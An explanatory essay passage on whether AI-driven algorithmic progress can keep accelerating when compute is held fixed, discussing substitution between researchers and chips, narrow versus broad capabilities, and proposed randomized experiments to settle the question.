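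The data don't show which of the two models is right. Whitfill and Wu had no figures for most companies' research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. A constant error in that ratio would matter little, but if the ratio changed over the years, the second estimate could be badly wrong. When they calculated the price of compute differently, the first estimate fell from 2.58 to 0.89, which is on the other side of the dividing line. Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, call the findings inconclusive.

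The second model also reveals a gap in the argument that better algorithms reduce the compute needed for experiments. If a company holds its training compute fixed and doubles its algorithms' efficiency, its best model improves, but a full-size experiment takes as many chip-hours as before. The company can test more models of last year's quality, but not more models as good as its latest. The efficiency gain therefore helps with experiments only if researchers can learn what they need from smaller ones.

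The evidence on that question is mixed. Muon carried over from small experiments to a very large model, but the ranking that Zhao and colleagues found at one size did not hold at the next. Jaffe and Sherburn found that Claude Opus 5.5 gets more from each chip-hour of experiments than the best human attempts, which supports Eth and Davidson's position. If that skill keeps improving, AI researchers could replace some experiments with better judgement about which to run. But Jaffe and Sherburn did not test whether the results held up in the largest models.

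*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025), by Whitfill and two co-authors, makes the opposite assumption from Eth and Davidson. In its model, new algorithms come only from compute spent on experiments, so capabilities grow in proportion to the growth of compute. Halving the growth of compute would halve the growth of capabilities, and if compute stopped growing, progress would slow towards nothing. The model leaves out research done by AI, so its results depend on the assumption that compute is the bottleneck and are not evidence for it.

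### Algorithms that need large training runs

Fixed compute could also hold back the training of the final model. As Gundlach and colleagues found, the most valuable past improvements saved more compute in larger runs. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate the danger with an extreme case:

capability = (the smaller of *A* and *T*) × *T*

where *T* is training compute. If *A* and *T* are both 10, capability is 100. Raising *A* to 1,000 does nothing, because there isn't enough compute to make use of the better algorithms. If capability were simply *A* × *T*, the same improvement would raise it to 10,000.

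But researchers may have found methods that suit large runs because they were looking for them. If so, an AI system told to improve itself on a fixed number of chips would have strong reason to look for methods that suit those chips, as university laboratories do now. The historical pattern is therefore a good reason to expect difficulty at first, but weaker evidence that progress would stop.

### Narrow and broad capabilities

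The loop requires AI that is good at improving AI, but that AI may improve more slowly at other tasks. Cunningham and colleagues call the abilities that help to improve algorithms "narrow" and those that affect the wider economy "broad". Finding a faster training method relies largely on narrow abilities, while running a hospital department requires broad ones.

Suppose that each 1% rise in efficiency increases the rate of new improvements by 1.2%, including the help from AI, so algorithms improve faster and faster. Suppose also that the same 1% rise reduces the response of broad capabilities to further gains by 0.3%, perhaps because there is too little data about ordinary work. The net figure for broad capabilities is then 1.2 − 0.3, or 0.9, so their progress slows down even as algorithms speed up.

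That would mean rapid advances in mathematics, programming and other work that a computer can check, but slow progress in messier jobs. Recent evidence looks somewhat like this. AI has solved famous mathematical problems, while Naam's figures show slower progress on real tasks inside AI companies. METR measured Anthropic's speed-up on well-specified tasks, so the acceleration could still be mostly narrow.

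A narrow acceleration might broaden. For example, a system used only to raise benchmark scores could discover a way for models to learn a new job from a few examples, which would help with almost everything. The acceleration could also end sooner if the missing abilities include the judgement needed for the next big idea in AI research, as Lambert's argument about friction in effect assumes.

More broadly capable models also earn more money, which companies can spend on chips, data and staff. Cunningham and colleagues show that this economic loop could sustain an acceleration even if the research loop were too weak to do so alone. Self-improvement would then work through scaling, as the absorption view predicts, and would depend on people continuing to build data centres. Local opposition led developers to cancel at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

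### Experiments that hold compute fixed

Historical data will probably not settle how far researchers can replace compute, because the two grew together. An AI company could find out by randomly giving some teams more researchers and others more chips for experiments, then comparing their progress. Whitfill and Wu hope to run such trials. Cunningham and colleagues admit the trials would be expensive and suggest using AI agents in place of the extra people. The cheapest option they propose is to survey managers about how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

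Doubling the number of researchers, however, would give managers little information about the elasticity of substitution between researchers and compute. If the two matter equally at first, twice as many researchers with the same chips would produce 1.47 times as much research at an elasticity of 2.58, and 1.33 times as much at 0.5. Managers would have to estimate the increase to within about 10% to distinguish these cases, and the developers in METR's 2025 trial misjudged their own speed by a factor of 1.4.

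With ten times the researchers, the figures are 4.6 and 1.8, far enough apart that even a fairly rough measurement could detect the difference. No company could hire ten times as many people for a few randomly chosen teams, but it could give those teams ten times as many AI agents while holding their chips for experiments fixed. It would then have to test the winning ideas in a full-size training run, since the dispute is partly about whether ideas from small experiments still work at full size.
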